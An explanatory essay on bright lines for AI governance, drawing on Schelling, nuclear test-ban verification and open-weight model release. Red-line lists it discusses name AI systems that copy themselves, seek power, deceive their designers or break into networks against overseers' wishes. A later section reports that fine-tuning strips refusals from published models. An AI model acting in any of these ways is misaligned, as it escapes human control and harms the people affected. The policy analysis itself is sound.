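# Discrete acts as bright lines for AI: weight release, open access, self-replication and removing human decisions

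## Lines drawn at acts and lines drawn at capability levels

A bright line is a limit so clear that both sides can tell, without much argument, whether someone has crossed it. In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, the more common term is "red line", meaning something that no developer or government should do, or let an AI system do, whatever the benefit in a particular case. Some proposed red lines are capability lines, which set the limit at a level of ability, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Others are act lines, which set it at a specific act. One such act is publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run and alter it. Others are letting a model use the internet or money unsupervised, letting it copy itself, and taking a person out of a decision such as a nuclear launch.

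Most current limits are capability lines. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI risk, and 16 AI developers signed safety commitments. Companies then published frameworks naming the capability levels at which they would tighten security or pause a release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reviews these efforts and finds the definitions largely qualitative, based on capability, or both. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the international debate, and adds that the debate is a poor fit for the countries it surveyed, which regulate how people use AI.

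Capability lines are hard to draw, even though what people fear is what a model can do, because capability rises gradually with no obvious place to stop. Rivals such as the United States and China also have no court or police force above them to rule on whether one of them has gone too far, so any limit between them has to work without outside enforcement.

### Why the limit has to stand out

The standard account of such limits comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described small games he had tried on acquaintances and colleagues. In one, two people had to divide $100 without talking. Each wrote down a claim, and if the claims came to more than $100, neither got anything. Of 40 players, 36 claimed exactly $50. In another, two commanders each had to send troops to a line on a map, knowing they would fight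 if their lines overlapped or left empty ground between them. The map showed a river, and 14 of the 22 players on one side drew their line along it, as did 14 players on the other side. The 15 players who ignored the river drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them would have matched.

Schelling called the river a focal point, which is a solution that parties settle on because it stands out to all of them. His samples were small and informal, though later experimenters got similar results with real money at stake. The river was not necessarily fair, since it might have left one commander with most of the good land. Schelling accepted that the disadvantaged side would often take such a solution anyway, because there was no other that both sides could find.

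The same reasoning applies to standing firm. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent and comes down to 50 can plausibly stop there. If the negotiator comes down to 49, the other side will expect further concessions, because nothing distinguishes 49 from 48.

Schelling applied this to war. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and he thought that "no gas" could hold as a rule where "some gas" could not, because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. His main case was nuclear weapons. They come in a nearly continuous range of sizes, and armies can deliver them in many ways against many kinds of target. A planner who wants to permit only small ones could draw the line anywhere, and so has no argument for one place over another. An army hit by a one-kiloton shell cannot tell whether its enemy means to stop at one kiloton or at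 five. A rule of "no nuclear weapons" removes that uncertainty. Schelling proposed asking people to write down separately a limit on nuclear use, with a prize if their answers agreed. He predicted that those who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would find matches and that the rest would find few or none.

This argument does not depend on nuclear weapons being physically special. Schelling (2005) pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that by the end of the 1950s engineers could make them smaller than the largest conventional explosives. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". Yet no government did, and by 1964 President Johnson declared that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small device that kills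 mainly by radiation, argued that its mildness would tempt armies to use it and so blur the boundary. Schelling found the same pattern with borders. During the Korean War the United States left airbases in China alone on the understanding that bombing raids started from North Korea, and Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

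Scholars dispute how much the line itself explains why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. Some political scientists doubt that a taboo exists, since leaders have seriously considered nuclear use several times and polls in several nuclear-armed countries find wide support for it in some circumstances. Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation, but it is probably incomplete, because the wars that Schelling discussed, including Korea and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, offered chances to use the weapons against opponents who had none.

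*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) provides evidence about what happens when a line is blurred. Altman collected data on every case since 1918 in which a state seized a piece of territory and presented the other side with the result. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. That is a high share, since most of the world's territory is presumably not ambiguous in this way. Altman suggests that states in a crisis look for ways to advance without openly attacking, and that vague limits give them the opportunity.

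### Why AI capability offers no such place

A model's ability, like the yield of a bomb, varies continuously. Test scores rise from one model to the next, and no score marks a clear boundary between safe models and dangerous ones.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, has found lines drawn at capability levels hard to apply. In September 2023 it adopted a policy of adding stricter safeguards once a model passed certain levels of ability, for instance in helping someone make biological weapons. Two and a half years later, announcing the third version of this Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company could not establish whether they had passed it. In biology its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was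 low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get a better answer, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Anthropic wrote these thresholds itself and had full access to the models. A foreign government judging them from outside would have far less information. Anthropic has also revised the thresholds. In March 2025 it split the one for AI research into two, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and one for the ability to speed up progress dramatically. Such a revision is sensible within a single company, but between rivals it would look much like the slide from 50 per cent to 49.

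A score also depends on how someone runs the test. The same weights score higher with a search tool, more time to reason or better instructions, and a developer can improve a finished model by training it further on one narrow skill. If two states agreed not to build any model that scores above 80 per cent on some hacking test, they would have to specify which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and test it again after every change. A state could evade the limit by testing a weaker set-up than the one it used.

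For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at the leading AI companies. The researchers were divided on red lines for AI systems that do AI research. One argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the risk that prompted it. Another expected that checking compliance would be a nightmare. A third thought that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the split is weak evidence about opinion in the field, though the argument about concreteness has force regardless of how many researchers share it.

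The objection also applies to act lines. Publishing the weights of a weak model crosses the line but harms nobody, and a laboratory can build a dangerous model without crossing the line if it keeps the model private. Act lines match the danger less closely in exchange for being easy to recognise. One interviewee described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which seems about right for act lines.

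Rules against specific acts often depend on capability too, because a workable rule needs a scope clause that says which systems it covers. A ban on publishing models, for example, should not apply to a spelling corrector. Drafters often define the scope by capability or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This brings back some of the ambiguity of capability thresholds, though it probably does less damage because it mainly affects models near the edge of the scope. The parties may disagree about whether the rule covers a middling model, but for a model far above the edge they only have to ask whether somebody did the prohibited act.

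### Two lists of red lines

Existing lists of red lines mostly do not meet Schelling's standard, and two of them are worth going through in some detail.

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held a two-day session in Beijing. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among those present. On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

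IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. They concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their designers and regulators. They are uneven as bright lines. The entries on self-copying, cyberattacks and deception are capability lines, so a model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would be over the line even if it had never attacked anything. The other two are matters of degree, since a system must not "unduly" increase its power or "substantially" help those who design the weapons. The signatories called for methods to make the lines testable before there was a serious risk of crossing them, and they put the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*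 repeats the demand about the burden of proof.

A year later nine members of a World Economic Forum council, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell, started from what makes a line a good one. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, from March 2025, gives three desirable properties:

- Clarity: the behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation is a severe harm that plainly offends against social norms.
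- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

Russell and his co-authors then offered nine examples and admitted that some of them fail. The examples are self-replication, breaking into computers, physical attacks on people, posing as a human, unauthorised surveillance, leaking private information, advice on weapons of mass destruction, defamation and discrimination. They thought weapons advice was hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. The law on defamation and discrimination differs between countries.

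Clarity comes closest to what Schelling asked for, but his argument also requires a gap, with no stable intermediate steps between not doing an act and doing it. "No training run above 10^26 operations" is clear, and an inspector with the right access could measure it, but a limit of 2 × 10^26 would be just as clear. Obvious unacceptability may matter less between rivals than it does in domestic law, since the river on the map had no moral standing.

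*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, accompanied the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The article compares how easily two of the Beijing entries, power-seeking and self-replication, can be defined. Power-seeking is hard to define because a persuasive answer to a user might count, and so might a request for more computing power to pursue a harmless goal. Self-replication is easier to define technically because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. For the harder entries, the article recommends first identifying what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the area between them case by case. A regulator with time and authority might proceed this way, but rivals who distrust each other have less of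 both.

### Acts of people and behaviour of AI systems

The World Economic Forum piece separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. Rules on uses restrict what people may do with AI, as the European Union's AI Act does for video surveillance, while rules on behaviours restrict how the system is designed. For example, under a rule on behaviours, an agent (an AI model set up to take actions with tools over many steps) must not spy on third parties through webcams, even if spying would help with a user's legitimate request. Russell and his co-authors expected governments to handle uses mainly with penalties after the fact, and behaviours at least partly with design requirements set in advance.

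For agreements between states, it is more useful to ask who decides. People decide whether to release weights, grant a model access to a bank account or remove an officer from the chain of a launch decision. A government can keep a promise not to do these things by refraining, though it must also make its companies comply. An AI system, however, may copy itself or break into another computer against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. A government that promises that its country's AI systems will never break into a foreign network is therefore promising an engineering result, and the OECD.AI article expresses doubt that developers of today's language models could prove that their systems will never cross such a line.

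Whether a line is drawn at a human act or at an AI system's behaviour changes what a crossing means to the other side. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, somebody chose to do it. If an agent turns up inside a foreign hospital's computers, the victim has to establish whose system it was (the problem of attribution) and then whether anyone sent it. A government may be reluctant to retaliate over a possible accident, and its rival may learn to claim that every crossing was one. The two kinds of line are still connected, because an agent can hardly break into a distant network unless somebody has given it a connection. A rule can therefore cover the human act of connecting the agent, one step before the behaviour that people fear.

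### When restraint pays

A limit with no enforcer holds only as long as each side expects to lose by crossing it. In Schelling's account, the risk of the enemy's response keeps an army from crossing a border. We can state this condition exactly with simple arithmetic.

Let g be what a state gains by crossing a line, L the cost to it of the other side's response, and p the chance that the other side sees the crossing. A state that crosses can expect g − p × L. A state that holds back does not get off free, because the other side may respond to a false alarm, a sign of crossing when no crossing took place. If the chance of that is q, holding back is worth −q × L. Restraint pays when −q × L is at least as large as g − p × L, which rearranges to:

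(p − q) × L ≥ g

Suppose that crossing the line brings a gain of 10 and that the response inflicts a loss of 50, in the same units. If the other side detects 90 per cent of crossings (p = 0.9) and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time (q = 0.05), the left-hand side is 0.85 × 50 = 42.5, far above 10, so restraint holds. If the line is blurred and p falls to 0.5 while q rises to 0.4, the left-hand side becomes 0.1 × 50 = 5 and restraint fails, even though the gain and the loss are unchanged. The loss would have to be 100 to bring the left-hand side back up to 10.

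With these stakes, p has to exceed q by at least 0.2, so closer monitoring does not help if it raises q as much as p. Suppose a state detects 95 per cent of crossings but also wrongly reports one 80 per cent of the time when nothing has happened. Crossing then adds only 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 to its rival's expected punishment, which is less than the gain of 10. The rival can expect most of the punishment even if it does not cross, so it still does better by crossing.

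Capability lines do badly on both q and p. Noisy test scores raise q, and p is low when a company keeps a model internal and no outsider can test it. This may become common. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use.

The condition assumes that the other side responds whenever it believes it has seen a crossing, and only then, and that its response always imposes the same loss L. It also assumes that the state deciding whether to cross knows all four numbers roughly and weighs them as plain averages. Real responses are less dependable, because they usually harm the responder too and it is tempting to let a small breach pass. A discrete line makes a response more likely. Schelling observed that a government that tolerates a dramatic breach, such as troops crossing its border, concedes that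 its territory is open to a gradually widening war, so it has good reason to react. Overlooking a two-point gain on a hacking test concedes very little, and so does overlooking the next two points, so a rival that advances in small enough steps may never face the full L.

The sum covers a single decision and leaves out the value of the line itself, an omission that biases the result in the other direction. Schelling thought that warring sides kept to such rules partly because, if they broke one, they could not count on finding another in time.

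### Four questions for any act line

Whether a particular act could serve as a bright line depends on the answers to four questions.

If people can do an act a little, and then a little more, there is no clear gap between not doing it and doing it. A line drawn at that act has the same weakness as a rule that allows "only small ones", even if its wording is definite.

**Who can see the act?** Observability is how likely another party is to learn of a crossing, how soon, and with how much certainty. It determines p and q, and it may differ between a rival government, the company's own staff and the general public.

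If a prohibited act can be undone, the parties can repair a breach or a mistaken response to one, and they can use threats to try to get the act reversed. But if the act is irreversible, a response punishes the breach without restoring anything, so the parties must rely entirely on deterring the act beforehand.

**Has the line already been crossed?** Schelling expected the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in limited war to disappear once they were used in one, because neither side could then count on the other to abstain the next time. In his 2005 lecture he was less certain, and allowed that a second use might have renewed the horror of the first. The tradition of non-use he was describing had itself begun after two uses, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

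## Nuclear test limits: a yield threshold and a ban on any test

Governments have tried both kinds of line on nuclear testing, which makes it the closest comparison in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It capped the yield of underground tests, meaning the energy each explosion releases, at 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 draws its line at the act rather than at a level, prohibiting nuclear explosions of any size. Seismologists are central to monitoring both treaties.

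### Why 150 kilotons

The 150-kiloton limit came out of last-minute bargaining inside the US government. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer to 150, having learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The highest probably won because it interfered least with American weapons plans and because a cap removed a possible Soviet advantage in very large tests. Such tests in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer hold them there, while the Soviet Union could presumably still use a remote Arctic island. Neither reason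 explains why the limit was 150 kilotons rather than, say, 160.

Other terms weakened the limit further. It took effect only in 1976, and for nearly two years before that both sides could test bigger designs. The American ones had yields two to seven times the threshold. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, in what became known as the "whoops" clause.

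### Reading a yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends pressure waves through the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record them. To get a magnitude, a seismologist takes the largest swing in the first few seconds of the record, divides it by the length of one wave cycle, takes the logarithm and adds a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the magnitude M. A second step turns M into a yield q, in kilotons:

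M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. American analysts used tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept the exact values secret.

The last term caused the problem because the rock under the two countries' test sites differs. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic wave, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old and cold and carries it well, so the same bomb registers as larger there. The United States already knew how big such an error could be from a 1965 test on an Alaskan island, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device.

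Once the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring service began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the service's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield formula needed a bias correction, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Because magnitude is a logarithm, half the correction leaves the square root of the original exaggeration. If the formula had exaggerated yields in Kazakhstan as much as it did at the Alaskan site, by a factor of 3.75, a 100-kiloton test would still have been estimated at 194 kilotons after a half correction. The true bias may have been smaller, but the corrected estimates were still too high.

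From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account for geology. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, depending on the method, and that the same method put about as many US tests above it. Ordinary scatter in the estimates would produce that pattern if both countries tested up to the limit and respected it.

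These critics were not entirely independent of one another. Van der Vink had directed the Office's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations around the Soviet site. Better support comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to want tighter limits. Its head of treaty verification told the Senate in 1987 that the statistics were consistent with Soviet compliance.

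### How little a high reading proves

US officials put the accuracy of their yield estimates at a factor of two, which means that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion will lie between 75 and 300 kilotons (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*). In 1974 officials had quoted the same factor at 90 per cent confidence, which the Office of Technology Assessment equated with a factor of about 2.5 at 95 per cent. A calculation that uses the later figure therefore overstates the accuracy of early monitoring.

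Errors of this kind are multiplicative, so the calculation uses logarithms. If 95 per cent of readings lie within a factor of two of the true yield, then ln 2 = 0.693 is 1.96 standard deviations on a normal curve, so one standard deviation is 0.354. For a legal test of 140 kilotons, the 150-kiloton limit is ln(150/140) = 0.069 above the true yield on the log scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations, and 42 per cent of readings exceed it. For an illegal test of 200 kilotons, the limit is 0.288 below the true yield, or 0.81 standard deviations, and 79 per cent of readings exceed it. The same method gives the other entries below, assuming analysts have removed any bias.

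| True yield | Reads above 150 kt, factor of 2 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 kt (legal) | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| 160 kt | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 92% | 98% |
| 300 kt | 97.5% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a high reading is less than twice as likely from the 200-kiloton test as from the legal 140-kiloton test. If an analyst initially believes that one test in ten is a 200-kiloton violation and the rest are at 140 kilotons, a high reading should raise their estimate of the chance of a violation to only 17 per cent.

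Requiring a much higher reading before accusing the other side reduces false alarms but misses more violations. A trigger of 300 kilotons would cut false alarms on the legal test to under 2 per cent, but it would catch the 200-kiloton test only 13 per cent of the time. In the restraint condition, p − q is 0.37 with a trigger of 150 kilotons, and no trigger raises it above 0.39. More accurate instruments help detect large breaches but help much less near the limit, where even with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test would read above the limit 30 per cent of the time.

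The threshold could still deter large and repeated cheating. A 300-kiloton test has about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A cheater also cannot control random error, since a 200-kiloton test is as likely to be measured at 250 as at 150. But these odds assume that the error is random. A bias shifts every measurement in the same direction, so more tests make the wrong conclusion seem better supported.

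Some American officials went further and treated uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency, asked to justify the charge of likely violation, replied that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban prolonged the dispute to delay a ban, and they quote a former Pentagon official who described much the same strategy shortly after leaving office. If they are right, better seismology alone would not have ended the dispute. But the threshold gave those who wanted a dispute something to argue about for nine years.

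### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic readings with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and engineers estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The method needs the host country's cooperation and careful placement, since an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

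In 1988 the two countries tested the method in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each side's test site and the other side's scientists present. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured the same explosion at 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. US officials said the test had complied with the limit. They were probably right, because even a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 can easily give a reading slightly above 150 kilotons for a 140-kiloton test.

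Negotiators agreed new verification protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists seismic monitoring for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, alongside on-site measurement of the shock wave. The main technical gain was calibration, because explosions of known yield at the Soviet site let analysts measure the bias instead of guessing it. Lamb expected distant seismic methods to match the factor of 1.3 after this calibration.

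The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because senators doubted the yield estimates. Exchanging the data would have reduced that doubt, but the two sides did not do so until June 1988. The Soviet Union carried out its last test seven weeks before the new protocol took effect.

### Was there an explosion at all?

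Throughout this dispute, both sides agreed that the explosions had taken place, and where. Verifying a ban on all tests requires only those facts. They are easy to establish for an explosion near 150 kilotons, because monitors only have to distinguish it from no explosion at all, rather than from one of 140 kilotons. Much smaller tests can be detected too. In 1985, instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the background noise.

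Seismologists must then tell the explosion from an earthquake. In the Soviet Union, they could rule out over 90 per cent of seismic events as explosions because the events were too deep or in an implausible place. For the rest, they compare the types of wave. An explosion pushes outward about equally in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce strong sideways, or shear, waves. Mining blasts are harder to tell from nuclear tests, though the Office of Technology Assessment counted fewer than one a year between 1 and 10 kilotons.

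The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors compliance with the 1996 treaty, has 307 of a planned 337 facilities in operation. They record waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions down to about 500 tonnes of TNT, one three-hundredth of the old threshold. At known test sites, analysts can compare a new signal with records of earlier explosions. Two Livermore experts cited in Liang (2026) thought this could lower the detection limit at those sites to a few tons.

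A cheater can raise the detection limit by firing the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. According to US National Academy of Sciences figures reported by Liang, a cavity in salt has cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, and one in harder rock would cut it by a factor of 20 to 40. In principle, a 10-kiloton test in hard rock could look like 500 tonnes. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that anyone could secretly dig a cavity large enough for such a test, and thought decoupling most useful for tests of up to a few kilotons. Decoupling therefore gives a cheater some room, but far less than the range of 75 to 300 kilotons around the old threshold.

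### Where a nuclear explosion begins

The ban on any test is also unclear at very low yields. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. The usual reading, known as "zero yield", rests on how the negotiating states understood the ban. According to Liang, they took it to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one further split, so the reaction grows. If the average is below one, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. On this reading, a laboratory may compress plutonium with chemical explosives as long as the reaction stays subcritical.

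Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out is a better physical boundary than 150 kilotons, because the two kinds of reaction differ in kind and not just in size. But an experiment just over the boundary may release less nuclear energy than the chemical explosive that drives it, and a distant seismic station cannot distinguish it from one just under. The parties can check such experiments only from inside the laboratory.

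A small violation of the ban also brings little gain, which partly makes up for the difficulty of detecting it. The National Academy found that tests with yields under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. An experiment that barely violated the ban would have narrower uses, including safety checks and corrections to computer codes.

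The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, which makes disputes over very small tests harder to settle. The CTBTO counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but the treaty requires ratification by all 44 listed states, and nine have not ratified. These include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, no state can demand the on-site inspections that the treaty provides for. The 1974 treaty had the same problem, because its means of settling doubts depended on ratification, which those doubts helped to delay.

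### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

There were disputes over very small events before the current ones. In September 1999 the CIA could not decide whether two events at Russia's Arctic test site were nuclear explosions. FAS (2000) counted the press report about this among those that most damaged the treaty's chances in the US Senate, which voted it down that October.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States, which had observed a voluntary moratorium since 1992, would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, that both denied it, and that Russia also threatened to resume testing. The zero-yield question matters here because Trump's phrase doesn't specify a yield. If the alleged tests were tiny, he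 might have meant only tiny American ones.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He alleged that China had hidden its testing by decoupling. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 near the Lop Nur test site. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and that independent experts did not immediately agree. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

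The monitoring body first replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February CTBTO added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below 500 tonnes, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. Its coordinates put the events nearly 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although signals this weak are difficult to locate. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong pressure waves of the kind an explosion can produce, but warned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test, which is weak evidence against an underground test that China meant to hide.

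Neither side has since settled the matter in public. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were quietly discussing China's arsenal amid American doubts about China's compliance. On 30 September the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test China is accused of conducting.

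These disputes are about much smaller events than the earlier ones. Under the threshold, any test near 150 kilotons could start an argument about its size. Under a complete ban, disputes arise only over events too faint for experts to identify, or experiments so small that whether they count as tests depends on the definition. The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War ended between the two treaties, and the pressure to test fell with it. The consequences of a small violation are also not necessarily small. DiNanno accused China immediately after recalling Trump's plan to resume testing. Banning every instance of an act therefore removes most disputes about measurement, but drafters should expect the remaining ones to concern the smallest instances, and should define in the text what counts as one.

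## Releasing model weights

Publishing a model's weights is easy to see, unlike a very small nuclear test, because the developer puts the file where anyone can download it, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A model released this way is called open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection for other programs). "Open-weight" is narrower than "open-source", since most developers who publish weights don't release the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, focuses on the weights because a user needs them to adapt a model to a new purpose.

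### What a download hands over

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer. Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close accounts. A downloaded model has no such screening, and nobody can revoke access to it, as *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) explains.

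Running a downloaded model requires suitable hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. That is far too much for an ordinary home computer, but companies and governments can buy machines that can run it, and many other people can rent them. The cost of computing limits some kinds of misuse more than others, because running thousands of hacking agents at once is expensive, while getting one set of instructions for a weapon costs very little.

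Late in a model's training, developers usually teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of model versions on Hugging Face whose makers have deliberately removed the safeguards. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Users can also weaken the safeguards accidentally by fine-tuning a model on harmless material. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

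A published model can also gain abilities after its release. Early in 2025, researchers took a Qwen model that the Chinese company Alibaba had published the previous September and trained it on 1,000 worked examples. It learned to reason at length before answering, and its scores in competition mathematics rose sharply. Anyone judging the danger of a release therefore has to guess what others will later be able to do with the weights. OpenAI tried to allow for this by training and testing a version of gpt-oss for malicious use. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives only a lower limit on what the model could be made to do, because outsiders can use methods that didn't exist at the time of the test.

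### Why nobody can take it back

After publishing a model, a developer can delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face to take down the page, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. A recall fails if even one person puts the file back online. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who downloads the file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reposts it is about 37 per cent if 1,000 people download it, and about 1 in 22,000 (0.999^10,000) if 10,000 do.

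Defenders of open release accept that it is hard to undo. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Microsoft and Meta, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues for permitting open models by default, acknowledges that withdrawing one may be impossible.

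Governments could still restrict the use of a model after its release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, observes that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which are all subject to American law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Such measures probably work better against a model of 1.4 terabytes than against one that fits on a laptop. But they only reduce use, and MacCarthy accepts that applying them to facilities abroad requires foreign cooperation.

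Some of the harm fades as software makers patch the flaws that a published model can exploit. Biological risks may fade more slowly. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence takes years even in the best case.

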